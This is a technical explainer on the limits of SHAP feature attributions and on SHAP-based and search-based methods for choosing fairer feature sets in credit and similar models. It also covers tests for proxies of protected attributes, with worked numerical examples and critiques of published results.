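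*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the defense that SHAP measures something other than relevance, and argues that scores with any other meaning would still mislead the people who use them. It also quotes a claim made for Shapley values, that a feature with no influence on a prediction receives a score of zero.

That claim depends on what counts as influence. In the example, feature 2 cannot change the output when feature 1 is 1, but it changes the output by 2 when feature 1 is 0. It is therefore not a null player, so the axiom does not require its Shapley value to be zero. The two sides agree on the calculation but disagree about what it should represent.

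The critics' early papers had a mixed reception. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) discloses that it was rejected by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and refers readers to the public reviews. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) reports that the problems occur often in models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. It also cites experiments suggesting that the SHAP software's output has little or no correlation with exact Shapley values, a separate problem for anyone who relies on the software.

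More recently, SHAP's critics have tried to repair it. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that the payoff is at fault, not the Shapley formula. They replace the model's expected output with a payoff that reflects whether the known features guarantee the prediction. Feature 1 would then receive all the credit in the first row of the example. The corrected scores still explain single predictions of a fixed model.

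Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a broader limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. SHAP has both properties, which roughly correspond to the efficiency and additivity axioms.

Two models with a single input show why. Let the input $x$ have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and take a person with $x = 1$:

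$$f(x) = 2x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$$

Both models have an average output of 0 and give this person a score of 2, so the SHAP value of $x$ is 2 in each. But increasing $x$ raises the person's score under $f$ and lowers it under $g$, so someone who knows only the SHAP value cannot tell whether increasing $x$ will raise or lower the score. Kumar and colleagues use this example to warn against treating SHAP values as advice.

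The theorem has exceptions. For example, if the analyst knows that the model is linear, they can calculate a feature's weight from its SHAP value, the input and the background average. For flexible models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then testing the model directly. To learn how a higher income changes the model's output, a lender can raise the income and run the model again. The direct test of dropping a feature is to train a model without it.

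### Rankings that change between training runs

With correlated features, a second training run on the same data may produce a different ranking. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can have all three of the following properties when features are collinear:

- It is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model uses its features.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when the team retrains the model.
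- It is complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features without ties.

If features A and B carry the same information, one good model may rely more on A and another more on B. A faithful and complete ranking must then put A first for one model and B first for the other, so it cannot be stable across models. For boosted trees with perfectly interchangeable features, each feature is equally likely to rank first.

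Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. In their lending example, a model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which typically have a correlation of about 0.70 to 0.85 in absolute value. Over 20 training runs that differ only in random seed, SHAP can rank income first in about half and the debt ratio first in the rest. A lender that drops the top-ranked feature would then be choosing partly by chance.

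They do not blame SHAP, which correctly describes each model, and they note that other attribution methods face the same limit. Switching to conditional SHAP does not help when the features have equal causal effects. Their repair, called DASH, trains several models with different random seeds and averages the mean absolute SHAP values. They suggest at least 25 models to keep changes in rank below 1%, and give a formula for the minimum number:

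$$M_{\min} = \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference between two features' average scores, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across training runs. If $\Delta$ is a third of $\sigma$, the formula gives 25 models. If $\Delta$ is zero, no number of models can separate the features, and DASH reports a tie.

Averaging SHAP scores across training runs makes the ranking more stable, but each score still describes models that had access to every feature. If half the runs produce models that rely only on A and half produce models that rely only on B, the average contribution to the parity gap is 0.10 for each. The lender would see that neither feature should rank above the other, but would still have to retrain without both to find that the gap closes.

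## Choosing the feature set

A lender with hundreds of features can't train a model on every combination of them, but SHAP scores can help it decide which combinations to try. Two published procedures use SHAP scores this way for fairness and robustness. REFRESH estimates how a model would behave without each group of correlated features, and context-aware SHAP combines three separate feature rankings. Other methods search over feature sets directly, average several models, or remove overlapping features before ranking the rest.

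### REFRESH

Sharma and colleagues designed REFRESH for feature reselection, so it starts from a set of features that a team has already chosen for accuracy. This is the baseline set. The procedure has six steps:

1. Measure the correlation between every pair of available features, including those outside the baseline set, and link the pairs above a threshold of 0.7. The Louvain method, a fast algorithm for finding clusters in a network, then sorts the features into groups that do not overlap.
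2. Train one model on all the features and compute its SHAP values.
3. For each group, subtract the group's SHAP values from every prediction. The result is an estimate of what the model would predict without that group.
4. Calculate the fairness or robustness measure from these estimates, and rank the groups by the result.
5. Remove features from the baseline set if they belong to the groups that the model would do best without. Add a few features from the groups whose loss would do the most damage.
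6. Train new models on the changed sets and measure their actual accuracy, fairness or robustness.

In symbols, the estimate in step 3 for a case with prediction $y$ and a group $G$ is

$$\hat{y}_{-G} = y - \sum_{j \in G} \phi_j$$

The analyst limits how many features to remove, how many to add, and how many to add from any one group. Adding a whole group would help little because its features carry similar information. People can also overrule the ranking, for example to keep a feature that plainly matters for the prediction or to exclude one that an earlier team rejected because its values were unreliable.

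The example of the four loan applicants shows how the estimates work. Suppose applicants 1 and 2 belong to the disadvantaged group, and the lender approves applicants with scores of 0.50 or more.

| Removed | Estimated scores of applicants 1 to 4 | Gap in approval rates | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.44, 0.42, 0.68, 0.78 | −100 points | 0.15 |
| Income | 0.52, 0.46, 0.64, 0.70 | −50 points | 0.10 |
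| Late payments | 0.50, 0.54, 0.62, 0.66 | 0 points | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.58 for everyone | 0 points | 0.08 |

A lender would remove late payments first if it ranked features for fairness, but income first if it ranked them for the margin. Removing income would still lower the margin, so a feature can rank first without being harmful.

REFRESH would probably put the two features in one group, as long as the analyst ignores the sign of their correlation, which is −0.9 among these applicants. Without either feature, the model gives everyone the same score, which closes the gap but makes the model useless.

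When ranking for fairness, the analyst should also ignore the sign of the gap. Sharma and colleagues rank the groups from the highest value of the measure to the lowest, which would place a group whose removal turned a gap of −0.10 into +0.10 above one whose removal closed the gap.

#### The base value and the scale

The paper's equation sets a case's predicted probability equal to the sum of its SHAP values, omitting the base value. This does no harm if the analyst subtracts SHAP values from the prediction, which already includes the base value. But an analyst might instead add up the SHAP values of the remaining features. With income removed, the sums for the four applicants are −0.06, −0.12, 0.06 and 0.12. All four would be far below the threshold, and the lender would wrongly conclude that removing income closes the gap. Adding the base value of 0.58 gives the correct estimates in the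 table.

SHAP values should also be subtracted on the scale in which they were computed. Sharma and colleagues write the subtraction in terms of probabilities, but they used XGBoost models, for which the SHAP package works in log-odds by default. They do not say whether they changed this setting. Suppose a case has a predicted probability of 0.90, and a group's SHAP values add up to 1.0 in log-odds. Subtracting 1.0 directly from 0.90 gives an impossible probability of −0.10. The analyst should instead convert 0.90 to log-odds (2.20), subtract 1.0, and convert the result back to a probability (0.77). The analyst could also compute SHAP values for the probability from the start, although this can give a somewhat different estimate.

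The published check of the estimates can't fully answer such questions, because it reports only AUC. AUC depends on the order of the predictions, so it stays the same if every prediction is too low by the same amount. The gap in approval rates and the margin depend on where the predictions lie relative to the threshold. An estimate could therefore match the actual AUC and still be wrong about fairness.

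#### Tests on lending and recidivism data

The main test used the Home Credit data, which had 307,511 cases and 466 features after processing. Sharma and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on all the features and kept the 184 most important ones as the baseline set. They then removed up to 50 features and added up to 50, in steps of five, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 combinations if the count includes the unchanged baseline. They trained a model for each combination and averaged the results over three runs.

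Many of the fairer models had a lower AUC than the baseline. One model was slightly better on both fairness and AUC, but it used more features. Among the models with exactly 184 features, the lender would have to choose between the most accurate and the fairest. Similarly, some models improved both the margin and the AUC, but only by using more features.

A table in the paper appears to show a much larger gain. With at most five removals, the fairest model had a statistical parity difference of −0.2689 and an AUC of 0.796. With up to 50 removals, the printed figures are −0.0267 and 0.788. Reducing the gap tenfold with such a small loss of AUC would be the paper's most important result, but the text never mentions it and points to the COMPAS data for more pronounced effects.

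The figure of −0.0267 is probably a misprint for −0.267. If so, allowing more removals narrowed the gap by only about 0.002, roughly the standard deviation between runs, while the AUC fell by 0.008. −0.0267 also appears in two other tables, beside values of −0.272 and −0.274, and the same correction would reduce the gains there to 0.005 and 0.007.

The AUC estimates were more encouraging, coming close to the AUC after retraining when Sharma and colleagues removed whole groups of features instead of single ones. In their tests, very low correlation thresholds led to much larger errors than very high ones, and a threshold of about 0.7 worked best on all their data sets.

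Grouping features by pairwise correlation can still miss a substitute. Suppose one feature is the sum of three independent features with equal variance. Its correlation with each is only 0.58, so a threshold of 0.7 would leave it in its own group, even though a retrained model could replace it perfectly with the other three.

The estimates also measure the effect of removing a group from a model with all 466 features, but REFRESH removes it from the lender's baseline set of 184. Removing a group may therefore have a larger effect than estimated, because the smaller set has fewer substitutes for it. The final retraining reveals such errors but does not correct the ranking that caused them.

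Sharma and colleagues ran smaller tests on COMPAS and on US mortgage data collected under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). On COMPAS, the fairest model used a single feature, the number of prior crimes. They point out that an earlier study of fair feature selection chose the same feature. However, COMPAS has only about seven features, so any of them would have been easy to test by retraining. Removing a few features left the margin about the same and lowered performance, while removing more raised the margin.

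On the mortgage data, the method found alternative models with both XGBoost and a neural network. This supports the claim that it works with different types of model, since it needs only predictions and SHAP values.

None of these tests compared REFRESH with the same number of random changes to the baseline set. Training 121 models will usually produce some that are fairer than the baseline, however their features were chosen. The tests therefore show that REFRESH can find alternatives to the baseline, but not how much the SHAP ranking contributed.

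### Context-aware SHAP

Context-aware SHAP, by Vellaichamy and colleagues, does not estimate what happens when a feature is gone. It builds a separate ranking for accuracy, fairness and robustness, and then combines them. Each ranking explains one set of cases against another, which serves as the background data. For a lender, the comparisons are:

| Ranking | Cases explained | Background data | Features to keep |
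|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Refusals close to the threshold | Correct approvals | Highest scores |
| Accuracy | Approvals close to the threshold | Correct refusals | Highest scores |
| Fairness | Protected group | Everyone else | Lowest scores |
| Robustness | Approvals close to the threshold | Approvals far from it | Highest scores |
| Robustness | Refusals close to the threshold | Refusals far from it | Highest scores |

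The score is the mean absolute SHAP value in each comparison. For accuracy and robustness, the analyst adds each feature's positions in the two lists to get one ranking. The three rankings then combine into a final score:

$$\text{score}_j = \alpha P_j + \beta F_j + \gamma R_j$$

Here $P_j$, $F_j$ and $R_j$ are the feature's positions in the rankings for accuracy, fairness and robustness, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ reflect how much each aim matters. Position 1 is best, so a lower score is better. The analyst drops features from the bottom of the final list and keeps the smallest model that reaches a minimum AUC.

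#### What the fairness ranking measures

The fairness ranking ignores the signs of the SHAP values, so it cannot distinguish a feature that widens the gap from one that narrows it. It also penalises a feature that varies widely but equally in both groups. The invented credit score with three standardised features shows both problems. Suppose each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within the disadvantaged group. The last row adds a fourth feature, savings, with the same weight as income and the same distribution in both groups.

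| Feature | Weight | Contribution to the gap | Mean absolute SHAP against the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | −0.18 | 0.50 |
| Tenure | 0.3 | +0.03 | 0.24 |
| Region | −0.2 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Savings | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |

The fairness ranking would keep region first, although region widens the gap, and tenure second, although tenure is the only feature that narrows it. Savings would rank almost as badly as income, although it contributes nothing to the gap. The scores mainly follow the size of the weights, because people differ much more within each group than the groups differ on average. Averaging the signed SHAP values would give the correct contributions.

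If the fairness score mostly tracks ordinary importance, the fairness ranking is close to an importance ranking in reverse. Take the extreme case in which it is exactly the reverse, while the other two rankings match ordinary importance. A feature in position $r$ out of $d$ by importance then has a final score of

$$(\alpha + \gamma - \beta)\,r + \beta\,(d + 1)$$

With equal weights, the features keep the order of an ordinary importance ranking. If $\beta$ equals $\alpha + \gamma$, all the features tie, and a larger $\beta$ drops the most important features first. Real rankings will differ from this extreme case, but it shows how the fairness ranking can cancel part of the other two without identifying the features that cause the gap.

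Adding positions also loses information about how far apart the scores are. Dropping from first to second place changes a feature's total as much as dropping from ninth to tenth, even if the first two scores are nearly equal and the other two are far apart. Because the method does not group correlated features, two duplicates would take up two places in the list.

#### Results against ordinary SHAP selection

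Vellaichamy and colleagues compared their method with selection by ordinary mean absolute SHAP on three data sets. The Bank Marketing data record whether a Portuguese bank's customers took up a term deposit, and German Credit classifies 1,000 applicants as good or bad risks. The protected attribute was marital status for Bank Marketing and gender for the other two, and the models did not use it as an input. In each cell below, the first figure is for ordinary SHAP and the second for context-aware SHAP.

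| Data set and model | Features | AUC | Parity gap | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 3 / 4 | 0.810 / 0.818 | 0.098 / 0.070 | 0.306 / 0.315 |
| Adult, XGBoost | 5 / 6 | 0.905 / 0.922 | 0.161 / 0.160 | 0.358 / 0.373 |
| Bank Marketing, logistic regression | 8 / 6 | 0.860 / 0.852 | 0.015 / 0.013 | 0.398 / 0.404 |
| Bank Marketing, XGBoost | 9 / 8 | 0.952 / 0.952 | 0.038 / 0.028 | 0.407 / 0.415 |
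| German Credit, logistic regression | 1 / 2 | 0.655 / 0.667 | 0.000 / −0.043 | 0.212 / 0.220 |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 4 / 5 | 0.630 / 0.670 | 0.020 / −0.038 | 0.209 / 0.211 |

The clearest improvement is on Bank Marketing with XGBoost, where the new method used one fewer feature, kept the same AUC and cut the gap by about a quarter. The gap fell by more on Adult with logistic regression, but the model used four features instead of three. The new method used one more feature in all four comparisons on Adult and German Credit, which may explain its higher AUC there. Comparing the methods with equal numbers of features would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the extra feature.

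On German Credit, the gap changed sign. Vellaichamy and colleagues treat any value of zero or below as fair to the protected group, so they count both results as improvements. If fairness means treating both groups equally, both results are worse, because the gap grew in absolute size from 0 to 0.043 with logistic regression and from 0.020 to 0.038 with XGBoost. By this standard, the method narrowed the gap in four of the six comparisons, one of them by only 0.001, and widened it in the other two. German Credit has only 1,000 applicants, so its differences could also be due to chance.

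Even the direction of the gap is uncertain. The paper defines it as the protected group's average model output minus the other group's. On Adult, this would normally be negative, because models predict high incomes less often for women. The table shows positive values, so either it uses a different sign convention or the model predicts low income. A negative value for German Credit could therefore mean that the model favours either women or men, depending on how the researchers coded the outcome.

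Vellaichamy and colleagues also varied the weights. They used equal weights in four comparisons, but set $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 1.5, 2 and 1 for logistic regression on Bank Marketing, and to 1, 2 and 2 on German Credit. A lender would need to choose the weights before seeing the final test results. The margins rose in all six comparisons, but by at most 0.015, and a larger margin may only mean the model is more confident.

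### Searching over feature sets

A multi-objective search trains a model on each candidate feature set and measures accuracy and fairness directly, so it doesn't need SHAP values and avoids the errors of estimating the effect of removing features. Most of these searches use a genetic algorithm, which represents each feature set as a string of ones and zeros, where a one means the model uses the feature. The algorithm keeps the sets that perform best, combines pairs of them, flips a few digits at random, and repeats.

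A search with two aims needs a rule for which feature sets are best. *Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Rehman, Nadeem and Malik, 2022) uses Pareto dominance, with the statistical parity difference and the F1 score as the two aims. One feature set dominates another if it is better on one aim and no worse on the other. The search returns the sets that no other set dominates, known as the Pareto front, and the user chooses one.

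The alternative is to give one aim priority. *Fair Feature Selection* (Brookhouse and Freitas, 2023) tested a search that does this against a Pareto search adapted from an existing method. The search chooses the more accurate of two feature sets if their accuracies differ by more than 0.01, and otherwise chooses the fairer one. Feature reselection has a similar aim.

Accuracy here combines the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the model identifies correctly. A model that gives everyone the same answer scores zero, so the search can't achieve fairness that way. Fairness covers four measures: the gaps between groups in positive decisions, false positive rates and false negative rates, and whether similar people get the same prediction. The search compares two feature sets under all 24 possible orders of these measures, and the set that wins under more orders counts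 as fairer.

Brookhouse and Freitas compared two searches on 21 problems, drawn from seven data sets and several protected attributes. One search gave accuracy priority from the start. The other produced a Pareto front, and they then applied the same priority to choose a single feature set from it. The first search was more accurate in 18 of the 21 problems. On each of the four fairness measures, it did better in 11 problems and worse in 10, with no statistically significant difference.

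The averages hide large differences. On the Adult data, the parity gap between men and women was 6 percentage points with the accuracy-first search and 19 with the Pareto search. For race, the gap was 15 points with the accuracy-first search and 5 with the Pareto search. Much of a Pareto search explores very fair but inaccurate models, which helps explain why it did worse at finding accurate ones. However, the two searches combined the fairness measures differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prioritizing accuracy.

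A team can also make fairness a requirement. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) describes a search that tries the smallest feature sets first. It stops at the first size where at least one set keeps the disparity below a chosen limit, and chooses among the qualifying sets of that size by predictive performance. A single useless feature can easily pass, because a model that can barely tell people apart treats both groups alike. The framework pairs this small model with a stronger one, but a lender that needs a single model should also set a minimum accuracy.

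The requirements can extend beyond fairness. In *Enforcing Constraints for Machine Learning Systems via Declarative Feature Selection*, Neutatz, Biessmann and Abedjan (2021) studied feature selection as a way to meet several requirements at once, including privacy and limits on running time. They concluded that it can help meet these combined requirements regardless of the learning method.

When a search returns dozens of models, feature importance can help in choosing among them. Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space*, group candidate models by the features they rely on. They first adjust the distance measure so that models with similar accuracy and fairness are close together. A lender could then choose between two equally fair models by picking the one that relies on features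 the lender can justify to applicants. The SHAP values describe models that already exist, so the method doesn't need them to predict the effect of retraining.

### Averaging models that each omit a feature

*FixOut* (Alves, Bhargava and colleagues, 2020) keeps all the features but reduces the model's reliance on some of them. It starts with a trained model and a list of features that the user considers sensitive, then uses SHAP to find the model's ten most important features. If any of these ten are sensitive, it trains a separate model without each one, and another without any sensitive features. The final prediction is a weighted average of the new models' predictions.

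The weights depend on the SHAP scores. If $c_t$ is the importance of flagged feature $t$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weights are

$$w_t = \frac{c_t}{1 + \sum_u c_u} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_u c_u}$$

where $w_t$ applies to the model without feature $t$ and $w_{\text{all}}$ to the model without any sensitive features. For example, if two flagged features have scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The first feature then affects only the model that omits the second, which has a weight of 0.2.

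FixOut kept accuracy about the same or slightly higher on four data sets across 30 repetitions. On a fifth, about credit card default, three of the four models passed FixOut's own fairness test, so it didn't change them. Its effect on fairness was less consistent. Several measures improved on German Credit, but the gap in false positive rates almost reversed. On Adult, the measures mostly stayed the same.

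The SHAP scores for one of the Adult models suggest why. The model uses AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, and the scores keep their signs.

| Feature | Original model | FixOut |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | −2.57 | −0.16 |
| Sex | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Relationship | 1.15 | −2.49 |

Alves and colleagues listed marital status, race and sex as sensitive, but not relationship. Reliance on marital status almost disappeared, but relationship, which carries much of the same information, became the most important feature. Begley and colleagues' network also switched to relationship when they penalised its use of sex. A lower SHAP score for a sensitive feature is therefore weak evidence that decisions have become fairer.

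In a model of law school data, the test did not flag race at first because race was not among the ten most important features. Race entered the top ten after FixOut reduced the model's reliance on sex and family income. The test can also miss a sensitive feature whose positive and negative SHAP values cancel. US lenders generally cannot use protected attributes as inputs, so a lender would have to supply its own list of suspected proxies for the test to find anything.

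FixOut becomes weaker as the list of flagged features grows. When it takes a simple average with $n$ flagged features, $n - 1$ of the $n + 1$ models still use any given one. That share is a third with two flagged features, half with three, and 82% with ten. *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data* (Alves, Amblard and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a hate-speech classifier whose features were words, the method worked with three words but less well with more, and that dropping several words together improved it. For tabular data, this suggests omitting whole groups of correlated features, as REFRESH does.

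The lender must also keep collecting every feature and run several models for each applicant. FixOut therefore lacks the main practical benefits of feature selection, which are lower costs and a model that is easier to explain.

### Removing redundant features before ranking

Redundancy pruning removes overlapping features first, so that SHAP does not split credit between them. *ReSHAPe* (2026) applies this to measurements from medical images, which often overlap heavily. It discards highly correlated features and then ranks the rest with SHAP. The method is meant to improve generalisation and interpretability, not fairness.

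For fairness, it matters which of two correlated features the lender discards. If two features have a correlation of $r$ and the first is uncorrelated with membership of the protected group, the correlation of the second with group membership can be as high as

$$\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

This is 0.44 when $r$ is 0.9 and 0.71 when $r$ is 0.7. An accuracy-based method can therefore treat two features as redundant even though only one is a proxy. A lender should compare how each feature differs between groups before deciding which to keep.

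The same formula reveals a drawback of REFRESH. With a threshold of 0.7, a group can contain both a strong proxy and a harmless substitute for it. Removing the whole group loses both, although replacing the proxy with the substitute might have narrowed the gap with little loss of accuracy. Pruning near-duplicates can also reduce robustness, as in the earlier comparison of four weights of 1 with a single weight of 4.

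### Computing cost

The methods differ greatly in how many models a team has to train.

| Method | Models to train |
|---|---|
| Pruning, then SHAP | One to rank the features, plus one for each size of feature set tried |
| Context-aware SHAP | The same |
| FixOut | The original model, one for each flagged feature, and one without any sensitive features |
| REFRESH | One with all the features, plus 121 in the Home Credit test |
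| Genetic search | Up to 15,150 with Brookhouse and Freitas's settings |

The figure of 15,150 models comes from testing 101 feature sets in each of 50 rounds, with three models per set for cross-validation. If one model takes a minute to train, 121 models take about two hours and 15,150 take more than ten days on a single machine. No published test has compared REFRESH or context-aware SHAP with a genetic search using the same amount of computation, so it is unknown which would find the fairer model under those conditions.

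For a data set with few features, a team can test every subset instead of using a ranking or a genetic search. Twelve features have 4,095 non-empty subsets, so training three models on each means training 12,285 models, fewer than the genetic search requires. With a few dozen features and a model that trains in seconds, a genetic search is practical and measures fairness directly.

REFRESH is most useful when a team wants to try limited changes to a model that is already in use, has hundreds of features and is slow to train. Pruning is quick enough to be worth doing before most rankings, provided that someone checks which feature of each pair to keep. Context-aware SHAP is also quick, but a lender would do better to replace its fairness ranking with signed differences between groups. FixOut makes sense mainly when a team may legally use a few sensitive features and would lose too much accuracy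 without them.

A team also has to decide when to stop training new models. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives upper bounds on how much further a search is likely to reduce the disparity. In its experiments on income, employment and mortgage data, the bounds were generally lower when the training method already included a fairness constraint. A lender could stop when the bound is too small to justify the cost of another round of training.

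## Protected information that SHAP scores do not show

After choosing a feature set, a lender cannot show that its new model treats groups equally just by checking that the protected attribute has a SHAP value of zero. If the model never receives an applicant's sex, interventional SHAP automatically gives sex a value of zero. The model can still rely on features that differ between men and women, as Begley and colleagues' network did with marital status and relationship.

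Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) found in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* that explanations helped people detect a model's direct bias but not its bias through proxies. Explanations also tended to make people agree more with both kinds of bias.

### When a zero is informative

The check works exactly in one setting, where the model is linear, the protected attribute is one of its inputs, and all the inputs are independent of one another. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) first proved this in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, and a newer version of the result appears in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis by Ferrara (2026), one of the paper's authors.

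In that setting, the SHAP value of the protected attribute is zero for everyone only if the attribute's weight is zero, because people differ in the attribute. The score then depends only on features unrelated to the group, so both groups have the same distribution of scores. Zero SHAP values for everyone therefore guarantee statistical parity at every threshold, while any non-zero value means that the two distributions differ.

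The proof fails when features depend on each other, as they do in nearly all credit data. In Ferrara's counterexample, a feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is its square. The model uses only the feature. The table adds a weight of 1 and an approval threshold of 1.5 to this example.

| Feature | Group (feature squared) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
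| −2 | 4 | −2 | Refuse |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Refuse |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Approve |

The model approves half of group 4 and nobody in group 1, yet the protected attribute has a SHAP value of zero for everyone. The interventional value is zero because the model does not use the attribute. The conditional value is zero because the feature averages 0 in both groups, so learning a person's group does not change the expected score. Comparing average SHAP values between the groups would not reveal the difference in approvals either, since both averages are zero. A real model could show the same pattern if two groups had the same average income but one had more very high and very low earners.

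### Predicting the group from SHAP values

Mougan and colleagues propose looking at all of a person's SHAP values together. They define equal treatment as

$$\mathcal{S}(f, X) \perp Z$$

where $\mathcal{S}(f, X)$ is the full list of a person's SHAP values and $Z$ is the person's group. The symbol $\perp$ means that the two are statistically independent, so that nobody could use the SHAP values to guess the group. The test has three steps:

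1. Train the model on one third of the data.
2. Compute SHAP values for the second third, and train a classifier to predict each person's group from them. This classifier is called the inspector, and it does not see the protected attribute or its SHAP value.
3. Measure the inspector's AUC on the last third.

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC reliably above 0.5 shows that the SHAP values differ between groups.

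Equal treatment in this sense is stricter than statistical parity. The SHAP values determine the prediction, so if they contain no information about the group, neither does the prediction. The reverse is not true. Suppose a score is the sum of two features, where the first averages −2 in one group and 2 in the other, and the second averages 2 in the first group and −2 in the other. The totals can have the same distribution in both groups even though the separate SHAP values almost identify the group.

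Ferrara reports tests on simulated data with 10,000 cases and three features, one of which was correlated with the group. When the outcome depended on all three features, the inspector's AUC rose with that correlation. When the outcome did not depend on the correlated feature, the AUC stayed near 0.5. A classifier that predicted the group from the input features gave a false positive in the second case, because those features contained information about the group that the model did not use.

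The census experiments compared pairs of racial groups on four prediction tasks in California. A second inspector took only the model's prediction as input, so it tested for statistical parity.

| Task | Groups compared | AUC from SHAP values | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income over $50,000 | Black and Mixed | 0.603 | 0.523 |
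| Employment | Other and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Same address as a year earlier | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

In the last four rows, the predictions reveal little about the group, but the SHAP values reveal much more. When the researchers assigned people in the income data to groups at random, the AUC was 0.501, as expected. Education contributed heavily to the difference between groups in the income task, and hours worked contributed less.

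A low AUC is weaker evidence than a high one, because the inspector may be a poor classifier. Among seven inspectors tested on an XGBoost model, the AUC ranged from 0.634 with a single decision tree to 0.821 with logistic regression. But logistic regression would score exactly 0.5 in the example with the squared feature, because it cannot learn that both high and low values indicate group 4. A team should therefore try several inspectors, choose the one with the highest AUC, and measure its AUC again on data not used to make that choice.

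A high AUC does not prove discrimination in the ordinary sense. A linear model applies the same weights to everyone, yet it fails the test whenever it uses a feature, such as income, that differs between groups. The AUC also does not measure how much the difference affects decisions. If a feature identified the group perfectly but had a weight too small to change any decision, a good inspector would still reach an AUC of 1. The test helps find group information that a model uses, but a lender still has to measure the effect on approvals.

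### Weak proxies that add up

Several features together can reveal which group a person belongs to, even if none does so alone. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, where the combination of sites a person visits can reveal their gender.

Suppose a lender has 25 yes-or-no features, such as whether the applicant shops at a certain store. For each one, 60% of the disadvantaged group and 40% of the comparison group have a "yes". The two groups are of equal size, and the features are independent within each group. Someone who guesses that a person with mostly "yes" values belongs to the disadvantaged group would be right this often:

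| Features used | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |

Suppose the credit score falls by 0.02 for each "yes" among the 25 features. Each feature has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.01 and adds only 0.004 to the gap between groups. But the disadvantaged group has 15 "yes" values on average and the comparison group has 10, so the total gap is 0.10. An unrelated feature with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05 would rank above all 25, and dropping any one of the 25 would barely change the gap.

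Grouping correlated features, as REFRESH does, would not find these proxies, because the correlation between any two of them is 0.04, below the 0.7 threshold. To find them, a lender would have to add up their contributions to the gap or train an inspector on all of them at once.

Tests of single features have the same weakness. Nirek Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes one that looks for any value or range of a feature where members of a group are concentrated. It treats the feature as a proxy if the group's share there reaches

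$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1 - \pi + B\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of all applicants and $B$ is the strength of evidence the lender requires. With $B = 19$, a value must be at least 19 times as common among members of the group as among everyone else. For a group that makes up 20% of applicants, the threshold is 83%.

This test can find proxies that averages miss. In a simulation, a value that only 1% of people had could predict group membership with 92% probability, even though the feature's overall AUC for predicting the group was 0.51. But in the example with 25 features, a "yes" is only 1.5 times as common in the disadvantaged group, so every feature would pass the test. The odds that an applicant with 17 "yes" values and 8 "no" values belongs to that group would still be about 38 to 1. Nirek Sharma of the lending company Upstart acknowledges this limit and suggests checking for unequal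 outcomes to address it. Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on the method.

Ferrara describes an extreme case in which two features behave like fair coin flips and group membership is defined by whether they match. Either feature alone leaves the odds at 50:50, but knowing both reveals the group. If the score is the first feature minus the second, everyone whose features match scores 0, and everyone else scores 1 or −1. Checking SHAP values one feature at a time cannot detect this difference, because each feature's SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups.

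### An audit of Taiwanese credit data

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, looked for hidden information about gender in 30,000 records of credit card customers in Taiwan. They used logistic regression and XGBoost models, with three ways of handling the shortage of defaults in the data. They ran each combination with and without non-financial features such as age, education and marital status, which gave 12 configurations.

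The models did well on the usual fairness measures, with an adverse impact ratio as high as 0.99 and gaps in approval and error rates close to zero. Their accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.78. Predicting repayment for everyone would be about 75% accurate on these data and would produce no gaps between groups, so the models' small gaps are less reassuring than they seem.

The researchers then trained separate models to predict gender from the other features. These reached an AUC of up to 0.65. Age was the strongest predictor, followed by marital status, but the credit limit and the most recent bill also helped. Including the non-financial features raised the AUC, so 0.65 overstates how well the financial features alone predict gender.

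The researchers also compared the SHAP values of men and women in the credit models. The t-statistic, which divides a difference by its standard error, was −6.98 for age, 2.40 for education and −2.09 for marital status. Age clearly contributed differently to predictions for men and women. The other two results are close to what chance can produce across tests of several features. A t-statistic grows with the number of cases, so it does not show how large the differences were.

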